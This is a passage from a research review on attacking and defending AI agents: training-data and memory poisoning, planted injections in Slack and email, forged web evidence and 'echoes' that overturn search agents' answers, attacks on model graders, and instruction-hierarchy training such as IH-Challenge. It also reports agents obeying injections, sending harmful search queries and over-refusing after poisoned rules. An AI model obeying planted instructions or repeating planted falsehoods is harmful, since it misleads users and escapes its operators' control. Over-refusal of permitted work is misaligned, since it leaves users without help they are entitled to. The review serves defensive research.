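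Data from a poisoned environment could easily meet these conditions, since most of the runs are clean examples of the same kind of work. However, Clarke and colleagues did not test recorded agent runs. Clean data is also not always necessary, as another of their models learned the backdoor without it when given enough poisoned examples. A batch that looks harmless when tested separately may still be harmful in the full training set. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing sources, but they have not tested this.

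### Agents that learn from their own episodes

Some agents keep learning after deployment by writing notes about their past work and consulting them later. Attackers can also poison an agent through these notes, without changing the model's weights. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, attacked a defence called Self-Evolving Defense (SED). After each episode, SED uses a language model to judge whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a security rule and stores it for future tasks.

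In AgentDojo's Slack setting, Noor and Jiang planted an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent, a Nemotron model, obeyed, and SED correctly identified the harm. But the rule SED then wrote often treated adding people in general as dangerous. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone before the attack, but only 18 after a single poisoned episode. The damage was limited to over-refusal, since the defence still blocked every injection in the tests and unrelated tasks were unaffected.

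This attack works only if the agent obeys the first injection. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, resisted the injections, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Environment poisoning also fails if the teacher ignores the planted text, because the teacher then produces no poisoned run. Making the teacher more resistant therefore protects the student too.

However, SED could also be poisoned without an attacker. Its judge sometimes classified a legitimate action as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel, and this could produce an unnecessary rule. Noor and Jiang reduced the damage by testing each new rule on legitimate requests before storing it. In a second set of runs, this check raised the share of legitimate requests that the poisoned agent completed from 52% to 88%. Because the rules are text, a developer can also read and delete them, which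 is not possible with a habit stored in the weights.

Successful episodes can also mislead an agent. *SkillPoison* (2026) studies agents that turn completed tasks into reusable instructions, or "skills". Noor and Jiang describe an attack that removes the conditions under which an action was appropriate, so the resulting skill causes harm when the agent applies it elsewhere. The attacker does not have to write or edit the skill, because the agent's normal learning process produces it.

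### How realistic the attacks are

All the agent models in these backdoor experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, far below the size of the leading models. Within that range, greater size did not reliably protect a model. In the pretraining experiments, attack success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Direct poisoning on τ-Bench succeeded in 47% of tasks with a 3-billion-parameter student and in over 99% with students of 7, 14 and 32 billion. It is unknown whether this pattern continues in much larger models with longer and more varied training.

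The amount of poison needed is a bigger obstacle for an attacker on the open web. The experiments poisoned 2.3% to 5% of the agent data, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about eight web pages in a million. But the absolute number may matter more than the share. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to poison models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much other data there was. An attacker who controls a popular tool might also reach many of a teacher's runs without planting text across the web.

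The attacker also has to guess which tools the student will have, because a backdoor that calls a particular tool is useless if the finished agent lacks that tool or calls it in a different format. Boisvert and colleagues answer that many business agents can send web requests, messages or support tickets, so an attacker could choose an action that these agents support. Their experiments assume that the attacker knows the format. This is reasonable for a public benchmark or a widely used browser tool, but less so for a company's private system.

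Finally, the trigger has to reappear. In the environment experiments, the student has to read the planted text again after deployment. Other triggers, such as the file paths used by Hu and colleagues, can reappear without the attacker's involvement. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates when the input reaches a certain length, so a long conversation can set it off without any action by the attacker. But the attacker planted this backdoor through fine-tuning data, and a page author may not be able to teach a student such a subtle trigger.

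As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document an attacker poisoning the training of a production AI agent. The *Data Poisoning Primer* from INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, presents four prominent cases, none of which involves such an agent. The closest is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, where users coordinated to feed it offensive messages. The case shows that strangers can corrupt a system that learns from live interaction, but Tay did not use tools to carry out tasks.

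The closest recent claim concerns DeepSeek's R1 model. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that a prompt referring to Pliny's published jailbreaks (texts that make models ignore their restrictions) worked on R1 without internet access. They conclude that R1's training data included the jailbreaks. This is plausible because the jailbreaks were publicly available on GitHub, but they report no confirmation from DeepSeek, and R1 may have relied on general knowledge about jailbreaks. Even if they are right, the poison was ordinary web text, not a record of an agent obeying an injection.

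## Search agents: what training on retrieved pages teaches about trust

False claims on a web page can mislead even an agent that ignores every command in its tool outputs. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

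Search agents are especially exposed to this problem because their job is to find claims and repeat them. Many researchers train them with Search-R1, Jin and colleagues' method. Like Zheng and colleagues' agent, a Search-R1 agent answers factual questions by searching and reading. It usually searches a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia, split into about 21 million passages, instead of the live web. The agent's reward is 1 if its answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

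This reward does not depend on the agent's evidence for its answer. An agent that copies the first plausible passage gets the same reward as one that checks a second source and gives the same answer, and copying usually works because Wikipedia is mostly accurate. A wrong guess scores 0, the same as admitting it doesn't know, so the agent loses nothing by guessing.

### A side effect on harmful requests

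Search training can change behavior that the reward doesn't measure. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affects a model's handling of harmful requests. They did not poison any pages, so the change they found is a side effect of the search training itself.

The researchers started with Qwen 2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model of 3 billion, all previously tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained each with GRPO and with an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The models searched either a local copy of Wikipedia or the live web through Google. The training questions were harmless, and the reward combined exact match with a term for correct formatting. A language model then scored the agents' responses to harmful requests,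 such as requests for advice on laundering money.

At first the agents looked unchanged, with average refusal scores within a point of the original models'. They often turned a harmful request into a harmless query, for example about the legal consequences of money laundering. The Llama agent was worse at this and sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web.

The difference between the trained models and the originals became clear when the researchers made them search before they could refuse, either by asking them to in the prompt or by writing the first words of the response. The trained Qwen models' queries were up to 68.6% less safe than those of the originals, and the trained Llama models' queries up to 69.6% less safe. Refusal scores fell by up to 23.8%, and the safety of whole answers by up to 31.8%. The trained models tended to send several harmful queries in a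 row, while the originals more often reworded the request into a safe query.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between instruction tuning, which taught the models to reword harmful requests, and search training, which rewards queries that closely repeat the request because they find the answer. Over 200 training steps, accuracy on ordinary questions rose as query safety fell. GRPO reduced safety more than PPO on average, perhaps because it gives every token in a successful rollout the same credit, including those in the query.

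They also found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to harmful queries, and added a penalty that reduced the reward when a query moved along it. Training with this penalty on only harmless questions restored safety to the original level with little loss of accuracy. They tested the penalty only against the same trigger, and ran each training configuration once.

### Do reliable tools teach over-trust?

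If a reward for correct answers can weaken caution about queries, it might also weaken caution about search results. Gros and Gleave (2026) reached this idea in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, after failing to protect language models that grade other models' answers. They placed each untrusted answer inside a simulated tool result. They expected this to make the grader harder to fool because tool outputs rank lowest in the instruction hierarchy.

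The experiment covered seven models and three grading tasks. For each arrangement of the prompt, an automated attacker had the same budget to find a text that would win good verdicts across many questions. Putting the answer in a tool result instead of the user's message raised the attack success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. The other 30 showed no clear difference. The effect was strongest in maths grading, where the rate rose in 17 of 21 comparisons. GPT-5.4 accepted the attacks 28% of the time when everything was in the user's message and 60% of the time when the answer was in a tool result. Adding a warning not to trust the answer reduced the rate to 2% when the answer was in the user's message, but the rate was 63% when the answer was in a tool result.

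Gros and Gleave speculate that models learn this trust in training, where search results and program outputs are usually right. Many of the successful attacks included a claim that the answer had already passed a check, which would be more believable coming from a real tool. But Gros and Gleave trained no models, so their explanation is untested. The effect also depends on settings. When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before grading, the success rate of attacks in tool results fell from 97% to 27%.

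Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, test more directly how search training affects what a model believes. They took 1,114 questions that require several steps and added "echoes", paraphrased copies of one unsupported false claim, to the Wikipedia collection, leaving the passage with the true answer in place. They then counted how often a model switched from the correct answer to the false one. With eight echoes, seven search agents trained by reinforcement learning and five models without that training switched on 58% to 73% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

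Search-R1 accepted the false claim four to five percentage points more often than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it came from. This fits the hypothesis that training teaches over-trust, but the study's other results are mixed. After training on the study's own questions with an exact-match reward, the same Qwen model gave in to eight echoes more often than the untrained model did (67.7% against 58.8%), but gave in to one echo less often (35.2% against 41.9%). Llama 3.1 8B gave in to eight echoes slightly less often after the same training (66.7% against 70.0%).

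The agents' main weakness was that they stopped searching too early. When echoes filled the top search results, Search-R1 searched about 1.9 times per question instead of 2.49, whether the repeated claim was true or false. Eight echoes overturned 25% to 34% of an agent's correct answers when it had retrieved the original evidence, and 70% to 85% when it had not. So agents could often weigh the evidence correctly once they had it, but their training had given them little incentive to keep searching.

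Search training had a clearer effect on the agents' willingness to abstain. Yang, Zeng and Li deleted the passages that supported the answer and told the agents that they could abstain. The untrained Qwen model abstained 47% of the time. After 100 steps of exact-match training, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

### False evidence against current agents

The agents in *EchoSpec* are small, but larger and newer models also accept false evidence. In the benchmark by Bi and colleagues, agents are asked for product recommendations and can search a fixed collection of 72,039 real web pages. The clean condition contains only these pages, and each of three attack levels adds 770 pages promoting invented brands. The brands and claims are the same at every level, so any difference between levels comes from the presentation, not the number of pages.

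At the first level, a page such as a forum post only asserts the claim. At the second, the page puts the claim in a natural setting, such as a buying guide or ranking. At the third, the page adds apparent support, including ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback. None of the pages contains instructions to the agent.

Ten models each answered 120 queries per condition, with and without a prompt warning them about poisoned evidence. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent recommended an invented brand, even weakly, after seeing it on a poisoned page.

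| Model | No warning: levels 1 / 2 / 3 | With warning: levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 38.6% / 51.6% | 17.2% / 19.6% / 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% / 47.6% / 46.8% | 33.3% / 49.2% / 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% / 32.3% / 35.9% | 10.9% / 24.2% / 18.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% / 50.0% / 60.9% | 34.4% / 47.6% / 39.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% / 63.8% / 65.1% | 54.7% / 51.7% / 46.8% |
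| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% / 37.7% / 40.3% | 29.7% / 35.0% / 38.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% / 45.2% / 31.7% | 25.0% / 24.6% / 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% / 59.3% / 69.4% | 35.5% / 42.6% / 60.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53.1% / 67.7% / 64.5% | 26.6% / 36.7% / 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% / 37.7% / 43.8% | 18.8% / 30.6% / 37.5% |

Without a warning, the average rose from 43% at the first level to 51% at the third, although several models did not follow this pattern. The warning helped most models but barely helped GPT-5.6-sol, and it made all ten models' answers slightly less useful.

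Agents rarely checked a suspicious brand, doing so in about 2% of runs without the warning and 17% with it. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then read a new page from outside the attack. Warned agents checked equally often at every level, so fewer checks do not explain why endorsements rose from 28.6% to 38.6%. Letting the models reason first helped both models tested this way, reducing Qwen3.8-27B's endorsements without the warning from 50.3% to 34.2%.

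The poisoned pages in that benchmark do not change in response to the agent. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an adaptive attacker, a language model that writes a forged document for each question and inserts it into the search results. The attacker compares its successful and failed attempts, revises its written strategies, and keeps those that work best. The defending agent receives descriptions of known strategies in its system prompt, and neither model's weights change.

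The targets were Qwen-Turbo, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1, each tested on 100 questions from each of three question sets. On the MuSiQue set, GLM-5.1 answered 82% of questions correctly without an attack. Its score fell to 41% under AuthChain, an earlier attack, and to 16% after one round of the evolving attack. An answer counts only if it is correct and the forged document did not disturb the agent's reasoning.

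Often the agent did not accept the forged evidence but could not resolve the contradiction, so it refused to answer, which Wang and colleagues call paralysis. In the first round on another dataset, HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted the forged evidence in 24% of cases and was paralysed in 65%. An attacker who only wants to stop an agent from answering may therefore not need to make the forgery convincing.

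Describing the attack to the defender helped some models much more than others. On HotpotQA, the description raised GLM-5.1's first-round score from 30% to 82%, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 11%. Averaged over all models and question sets, the evolving attack caused acceptance or paralysis in 60.5% to 64.9% of cases even when the defender knew the current strategies. AuthChain did so in 37.5% of cases under the same condition.

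Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train models like those in these two studies. Neither study compares the same model before and after such training, though, so the results show how vulnerable current agents are but not whether reinforcement learning made them so.

### Why ignoring instructions does not settle what to believe

A developer can give an agent the fairly simple rule that text in a tool output has no authority to set new tasks, but no equally simple rule works for deciding which factual claims to believe. An agent has to believe some of its search results to have any reason to search, but if it believed all of them, it would recommend Apollo-9.

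Relying on the model's memory does not solve this. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that models know popular subjects well but are unreliable on obscure ones. When memory and a retrieved page disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The paper therefore argues against always favouring either one, and for combining evidence about what the model knows with an estimate of the source's reliability that the user can set.

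Labels that mark sources as trustworthy can create another shortcut. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) found that swapping such labels made models more or less confident, as intended, but some models also changed their verdicts, mostly to or from "not enough information". Reinforcement learning could strengthen this reliance on labels even though trust was not part of the reward. An attacker who obtained a trusted label could benefit from it.

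A model can also resist commands in its search results but still repeat false claims from them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, gave a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters search results that mixed true evidence with false statements and injections. The model followed an injection in only 5.1% of the cases that contained one, but it repeated forbidden content, such as a known false statement, in 72.6% of all cases. The second figure may be too high, because the automatic check also searched the model's reasoning and could count a phrase that the model mentioned without accepting.

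### Training on conflicting evidence

Chen, Li and colleagues then tried to teach the model to choose between good and bad evidence. They trained it on 1,300 examples with a reward of +1 for a correct, complete answer that adopted no forbidden content, −1 for adopting forbidden content or failing to search, and 0 for other failures. They also penalised long responses. As graded by a language model, the share of fully successful answers rose from 22.5% to 26.5%, and adoption of forbidden content fell from 72.6% to 68.9%. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model followed injections slightly more often than before (5.8%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

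False evidence in training can also teach an agent to distrust its sources too much. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, corrupted 5% of the training samples for several search agents. They chose questions that the model could answer from memory and replaced the correct search results with misleading ones. On these questions, rollouts that relied on memory earned more reward, and so a higher advantage, than rollouts that followed the search results.

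The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent's average accuracy fell from 41.5% to 37.6%. Its rate of "evidence fabrication", meaning reasoning not based on the retrieved text, rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, apparently in the 3-billion-parameter version. Huang and colleagues interpret this as learned distrust of outside sources. Their experiments, unlike the backdoor experiments, put misleading tool outputs into reinforcement learning itself. But the researchers chose which questions to corrupt, which a stranger who controls a few web pages could not easily do. The training also made the agent less reliable in general rather than giving it a hidden behaviour.

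The paper's method, SOAR, held up better. For each query, the model also writes what it recalls, without the rest of the task in its context. This recalled text is then placed next to the search results, and the model states which of the two sources it is using. It gets extra reward if its answer matches that source. With the same corruption, accuracy fell from 44.8% to 42.9% in the larger model. Fabrication rose only from 4.1% to 4.4%, apparently in the smaller model.

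*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) makes a related comparison between the rewards a model earns when it answers each question with and without retrieved text. Training uses this comparison to teach the model when to ignore misleading text. The paper reports a 22.89% improvement over earlier methods when the retrieved text contradicts the facts, with no loss when the text is accurate.

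The largest gains against repeated false claims come from the training method in *EchoSpec*. For each question, *EchoSpec* uses several versions of the document collection. Some add copies of the original evidence or echoes of a true or false claim, while the correct answer stays the same. Others rewrite the evidence so that the answer changes, or delete it so that the agent should abstain. The true and false echoes have the same wording apart from the answer, so the agent cannot tell them apart by their style or by how many there are.

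The training has two stages, because an untrained agent rarely searches past the echoes and reinforcement learning would have little good behaviour to strengthen. In the first stage, a 32-billion-parameter model receives hints about which articles lead to the answer. The researchers keep its successful attempts, remove the hints, and fine-tune the smaller agent on them. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the following reward:

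- +1 for a correct answer if the agent retrieved the original evidence, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing
- +0.25 for a correct answer without retrieving that evidence
- 0 for abstaining on a question that has an answer
- −0.1 for anything else

The agent receives a separate bonus of up to 0.45 for finding the original evidence and the articles that lead to it, regardless of its final answer.

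The penalty for wrong answers determines when guessing pays. Suppose the agent has the evidence, its answer is correct with probability *p*, and a wrong answer costs λ. Answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0, so the agent should answer only if

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

Under exact match, λ is 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With λ = 0.1, a guess is worth making only if its chance of being right is above about 9%. With λ = 1, that threshold would be 50%.

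Standard GRPO can make the size of this penalty irrelevant. If two of eight attempts abstain and six give wrong answers, the abstentions get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58, whatever the value of λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. In a trial with λ = 0.1, this raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore subtract the average reward but do not divide by the standard deviation.

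| Model and training | Overturned by 1 echo | Overturned by 8 echoes | Accuracy with 8 echoes | Abstains when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no search training | 41.9% | 58.8% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no search training | 37.3% | 70.0% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
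| Llama 3.1 8B, exact match | 33.8% | 66.7% | 9.8% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, EchoSpec | 11.1% | 30.6% | 17.2% | 52.5% |

Both stages mattered. Fine-tuning alone left the Qwen agent at 47.2% with eight echoes, and reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers but no prior fine-tuning left it at 69.4%. Abstention remained imprecise, since the Qwen agent trained with both stages also abstained on 27.8% of questions whose evidence was present. Accuracy with eight echoes roughly tripled, but only to 16.7%, partly because the agent found the original evidence in only about a quarter of cases.

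Filtering the search results can add to the gains from training. A filter called TrustRAG, which removes clusters of suspiciously similar passages, lowered the untrained Qwen model's rate to 22.8% with eight echoes but only to 35.4% with one, when there was no cluster to detect. Combining the filter with EchoSpec gave rates of 12.8% and 13.8%, respectively. These tests used a fixed Wikipedia collection and echoes that did not change in response to the agent, so they do not show how well the training would work against evolving forgeries like those of Wang and colleagues.

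## Instruction hierarchy training: from the 2024 proposal to IH-Challenge

Developers rank instructions by source, with the system prompt at the top and tool outputs at the bottom, and train the model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. OpenAI researchers proposed this instruction hierarchy in 2024, and in March 2026 the company published IH-Challenge, a set of reinforcement learning tasks for training models to follow it. Developers have no such simple rule for which search results an agent should believe.

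### The 2024 proposal

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) wrote that language models at the time often gave instructions from any source the same priority, and compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed giving system messages the highest priority, followed by user messages and then tool outputs. OpenAI later added a rank for developers between system and user.

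A low-ranking instruction can still be worth following. If the system message sets up a chatbot that sells cars and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the chatbot should do so because the two instructions don't conflict. Wallace and colleagues call such instructions aligned. Misaligned instructions either contradict a higher-ranking instruction or are unrelated to it. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where possible, and refuse only if it cannot otherwise continue.

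Aligned and misaligned instructions needed different training examples. For aligned instructions, a language model wrote a request with several parts, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into separate instructions. The researchers placed these at different ranks in the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them.

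The 2024 proposal built its training examples for tool outputs from existing examples of a model browsing the web. A second model inserted instructions into the search results. It was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when its insertions confused the original model. The correct answer in each training example was the one from before the insertion. Instructions were planted only in browsing results, to test whether the training generalized to other tools.

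Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained the same way without them. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%. Resistance to attacks they had left out of training, including injections through tools other than browsing, improved by up to 34%. Training worked much better than describing the hierarchy in the system message. However, the model became more likely to refuse harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

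The training data treated every instruction in a tool output as misaligned. This rule is simpler than the proposal's definition, which counts a web page's invitation to click for a basketball score as aligned if the user wants the score. An inbox assistant that fully learned the rule could not complete the action items in its user's mail. Wallace and colleagues left this problem for later work, along with instructions hidden in images and audio. They expected strong attacks to still succeed and planned to train against them more directly.

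### The rule as a formula

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting from the top. The set of acceptable responses then shrinks one role at a time:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if at least one response belongs to both sets

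*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the inbox assistant's system message forbids sending files outside the company, the developer wants all answers in English, and the user asks for a summary of the day's mail. After three steps, *B*₃ contains every response that summarizes the mail in English and sends no files outside the company. The twentieth email, a tool message, tells the assistant to forward a file to an outside address. No response in *B*₃ does that, so the rule drops the email's instruction and *B*₄ is the same as *B*₃. If the email had instead asked readers to use a project's new name, some responses in *B*₃ would comply, and the rule would keep the request.

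This outcome depends on the system message's ban on sending files. Without the ban, the assistant could satisfy all four roles by summarising the mail in English and also forwarding the file, so the formula would require it to do both. To stop this, a higher role has to add the constraint that the assistant takes no action its user did not ask for. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, has a similar effect because it gives tool outputs no authority by default, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Context Gets Root*. A user can still grant some authority, for example by asking the assistant to complete every action item in the mail.

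### Easy tasks with reliable graders

Guo and colleagues describe three ways reinforcement learning on such conflicts can go wrong. A model may fail because the task is hard, even though it understood which instruction had priority. A language model acting as the judge may make mistakes. And the model being trained may learn a shortcut, such as refusing every request that mentions a password.

In one reported example of a judge's mistake, a system message required the sentiment of a text as one of three lowercase labels, and a lower-ranking message called for a capital letter. The model correctly answered in lowercase, but the judge declared the attacker the winner.

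A short Python program therefore grades each IH-Challenge task. The task contains a high-ranking instruction and a blank for a lower-ranking message, which an attacker fills in during training. For example, one system message contains a secret PIN and forbids the model to reveal it, so the program only has to check the response for those four digits. The correct behaviour is the same whatever the attacker writes, so the grader remains valid.

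This requirement excludes many important conflicts. For instance, Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because a simple program cannot judge whether an answer is harmful. The tasks also had to stay easy under attack. If an attacker could turn a small counting exercise into one with thousands of words, the model might fail because it counts badly, and the attacker would learn to write hard puzzles instead of conflicting instructions.

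A language model drafted the tasks and graders, together with sample responses that should pass or fail. Guo and colleagues kept a task only if its grader sorted the samples correctly, and then reviewed the tasks by hand. The resulting tasks fall into four families.

| Family | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-constraint | Keep one rule | Never reveal a PIN |
| Multi-constraint | Keep two to six rules at once | Answer in a set data format, include a certain word and never reveal a PIN |
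| Input-conditioned | Extract information from a message and report it in a strict format | Report the last city that the message names |
| Anti-over-refusal | Answer a harmless request that looks forbidden | Make up a PIN for testing while keeping the real one secret |

The input-conditioned family is the closest to reading a tool output, because the model has to treat a whole message, including any instructions in it, as material to process. In the anti-over-refusal family, the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look suspicious, and the model fails if it refuses.

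### An attacker that tests before each update

The attacker is a language model without safety guardrails, and its weights do not change during training. For each task, it works against the current version of the model being trained, the defender:

1. The attacker reads the high-ranking instruction and writes a message meant to make the defender break it.
2. A testing tool puts the message in the blank, obtains a response from the defender and runs the grader.
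3. The attacker sees the result, sometimes along with the defender's response, and revises its message. It repeats this until it stops or has used up its allowance of tests.
4. The last message becomes part of the training task. The defender answers it several times, the grader scores each answer, and training adjusts the defender's weights.

The attacker doesn't learn from one task to the next, but its attacks become harder over time because a message that worked on an earlier defender may fail against the current one. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, so that the defender would keep its other abilities.

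Because the tasks are easy, an answer that ignores a strong attack will probably pass, so training can reinforce even rare resistance.

### Results for GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini this way and named the result GPT-5-Mini-R. On 16 benchmarks, its average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness is the share of prompts on which the response follows the highest-ranking rules despite a conflict. The table shows the average and some individual results.

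| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks in which adaptive human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Robustness, OpenAI's internal injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Robustness, CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Robustness, system–user conflicts | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Robustness, system–developer conflicts | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
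| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Human attackers were one of the harder tests, because they could keep revising their messages. OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers in the United States and offered a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type, to be shared among those who succeeded. The workers made about 52 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini-R, compared with 33 against the original model, and still succeeded much less often. But the tasks were of the same types the model had seen in training, so the result does not show how well an agent with an inbox and a browser would resist equally determined people.

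Results on the two injection tests were mixed. OpenAI's internal test uses attacks that try to make an agent take actions such as sending malicious emails, and the trained model resisted them all. However, these attacks were fixed in advance, so the result does not rule out new attacks that work. GPT-5-Mini already scored 0.88 on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark that also includes malicious instructions in tool outputs. Training raised the score to only 0.91, so the model still failed on 9% of the test.

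Training also reduced unsafe behaviour when the system prompt contained a safety policy, from 6.6% to 0.7% on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the hierarchy, since a harmful user request conflicts with a higher-ranked policy.

The anti-over-refusal tasks were essential for keeping the model useful. Trained on all four task families, the model scored 0.950 on tests of over-refusal, where a higher score means fewer needless refusals. Without the anti-over-refusal family, it scored 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Its robustness to attacks rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, so a developer who measured only robustness would have chosen the less useful model.

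The model lost some quality even with all four families. Its scores on difficult science and maths questions hardly changed, but it won fewer comparisons with o1 on typical ChatGPT questions, and its style scored lower on a measure of user preference. OpenAI's blog post *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions". The declines are small, but a developer would have to weigh them against the gain in security.

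### What a trained attacker achieved

Guo and colleagues then froze GPT-5-Mini-R and trained an attacker against it, starting from a version of GPT-5 that they had fine-tuned to remove its safety guardrails. They used the IH-Challenge tasks with the reward reversed, so the attacker earned a reward whenever the grader found that GPT-5-Mini-R had broken a rule. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose gradually during training. GPT-5-Mini-R therefore still had weaknesses that an attacker could learn to exploit, even on the kinds of task it had trained on.

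An output monitor, which was a second copy of the model, read the conversation and checked whether the response followed the hierarchy. With the monitor in place, the trained attacker succeeded less often on all three task families in the experiment, and human attackers succeeded in 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%.

Other safeguards were less useful after training. For example, repeating the high-ranking instruction after the low-ranking message made GPT-5-Mini more robust and only slightly less capable. For GPT-5-Mini-R, such safeguards brought small gains in robustness but reduced capability more than they did for GPT-5-Mini, and some reduced both robustness and capability. Guo and colleagues suggest training attacker and defender at the same time (self-play) as a next step, and suspect that code-based graders may be necessary for this to work as intended.

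### From short rule conflicts to tool outputs

IH-Challenge consists of short conflicts between rules. In the examples that Guo and colleagues publish, a system or developer instruction conflicts with a hostile user message, and none contains a tool message. An agent trained on IH-Challenge has to generalize from cases like a forbidden word in a chat to instructions in a stranger's email in the middle of a long task. Its resistance to injections therefore depends largely on transfer, for which the internal test provides strong evidence and CyberSecEval 2 only weak evidence. Training also did not improve results on conflicts between system and developer messages, so what a model learns about ranks does not transfer equally to every pair of ranks. Gros and Gleave's graders were often easier to fool when the hostile text arrived as a tool result, which shows that a model can even trust tool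 messages, the lowest rank, more than user messages.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, measured this transfer after similar training. They used GRPO to train small open models on 7,192 tasks with code graders. A language model had rewritten half of the user messages to conflict with the system message. The trained models reason about how the two messages relate before answering. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on a benchmark of conflicting instructions rose from 46.5% to 63.5%, but only from 33.3% to 38.7% on the part with conflicts in tool outputs. The reasoning also reduced over-refusal. A 14-billion-parameter model trained and tested without it complied with only 12.8% of harmless requests, compared with 96.4% for the version that reasoned. Unlike in IH-Challenge, the conflicting messages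 were written once and never adapted to the model. Guo and colleagues also think these tasks are harder for reasons unrelated to the hierarchy and more likely to teach over-refusal.

The type of conflict in the training data may explain some of the weak transfer. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals (what to do) from constraints (limits on how to do it). They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in a similar training set from NVIDIA. But the inbox assistant faces a conflict between two goals, since its user asks for a summary and the email contains an instruction to forward a file.

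Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 artificial conflicts of this kind. In one, the system message contains an instruction to put the user's message between tags, while the user's message contains an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's instruction without carrying it out. The model learns to treat an instruction as data, as an agent needs to do with instructions in an email.

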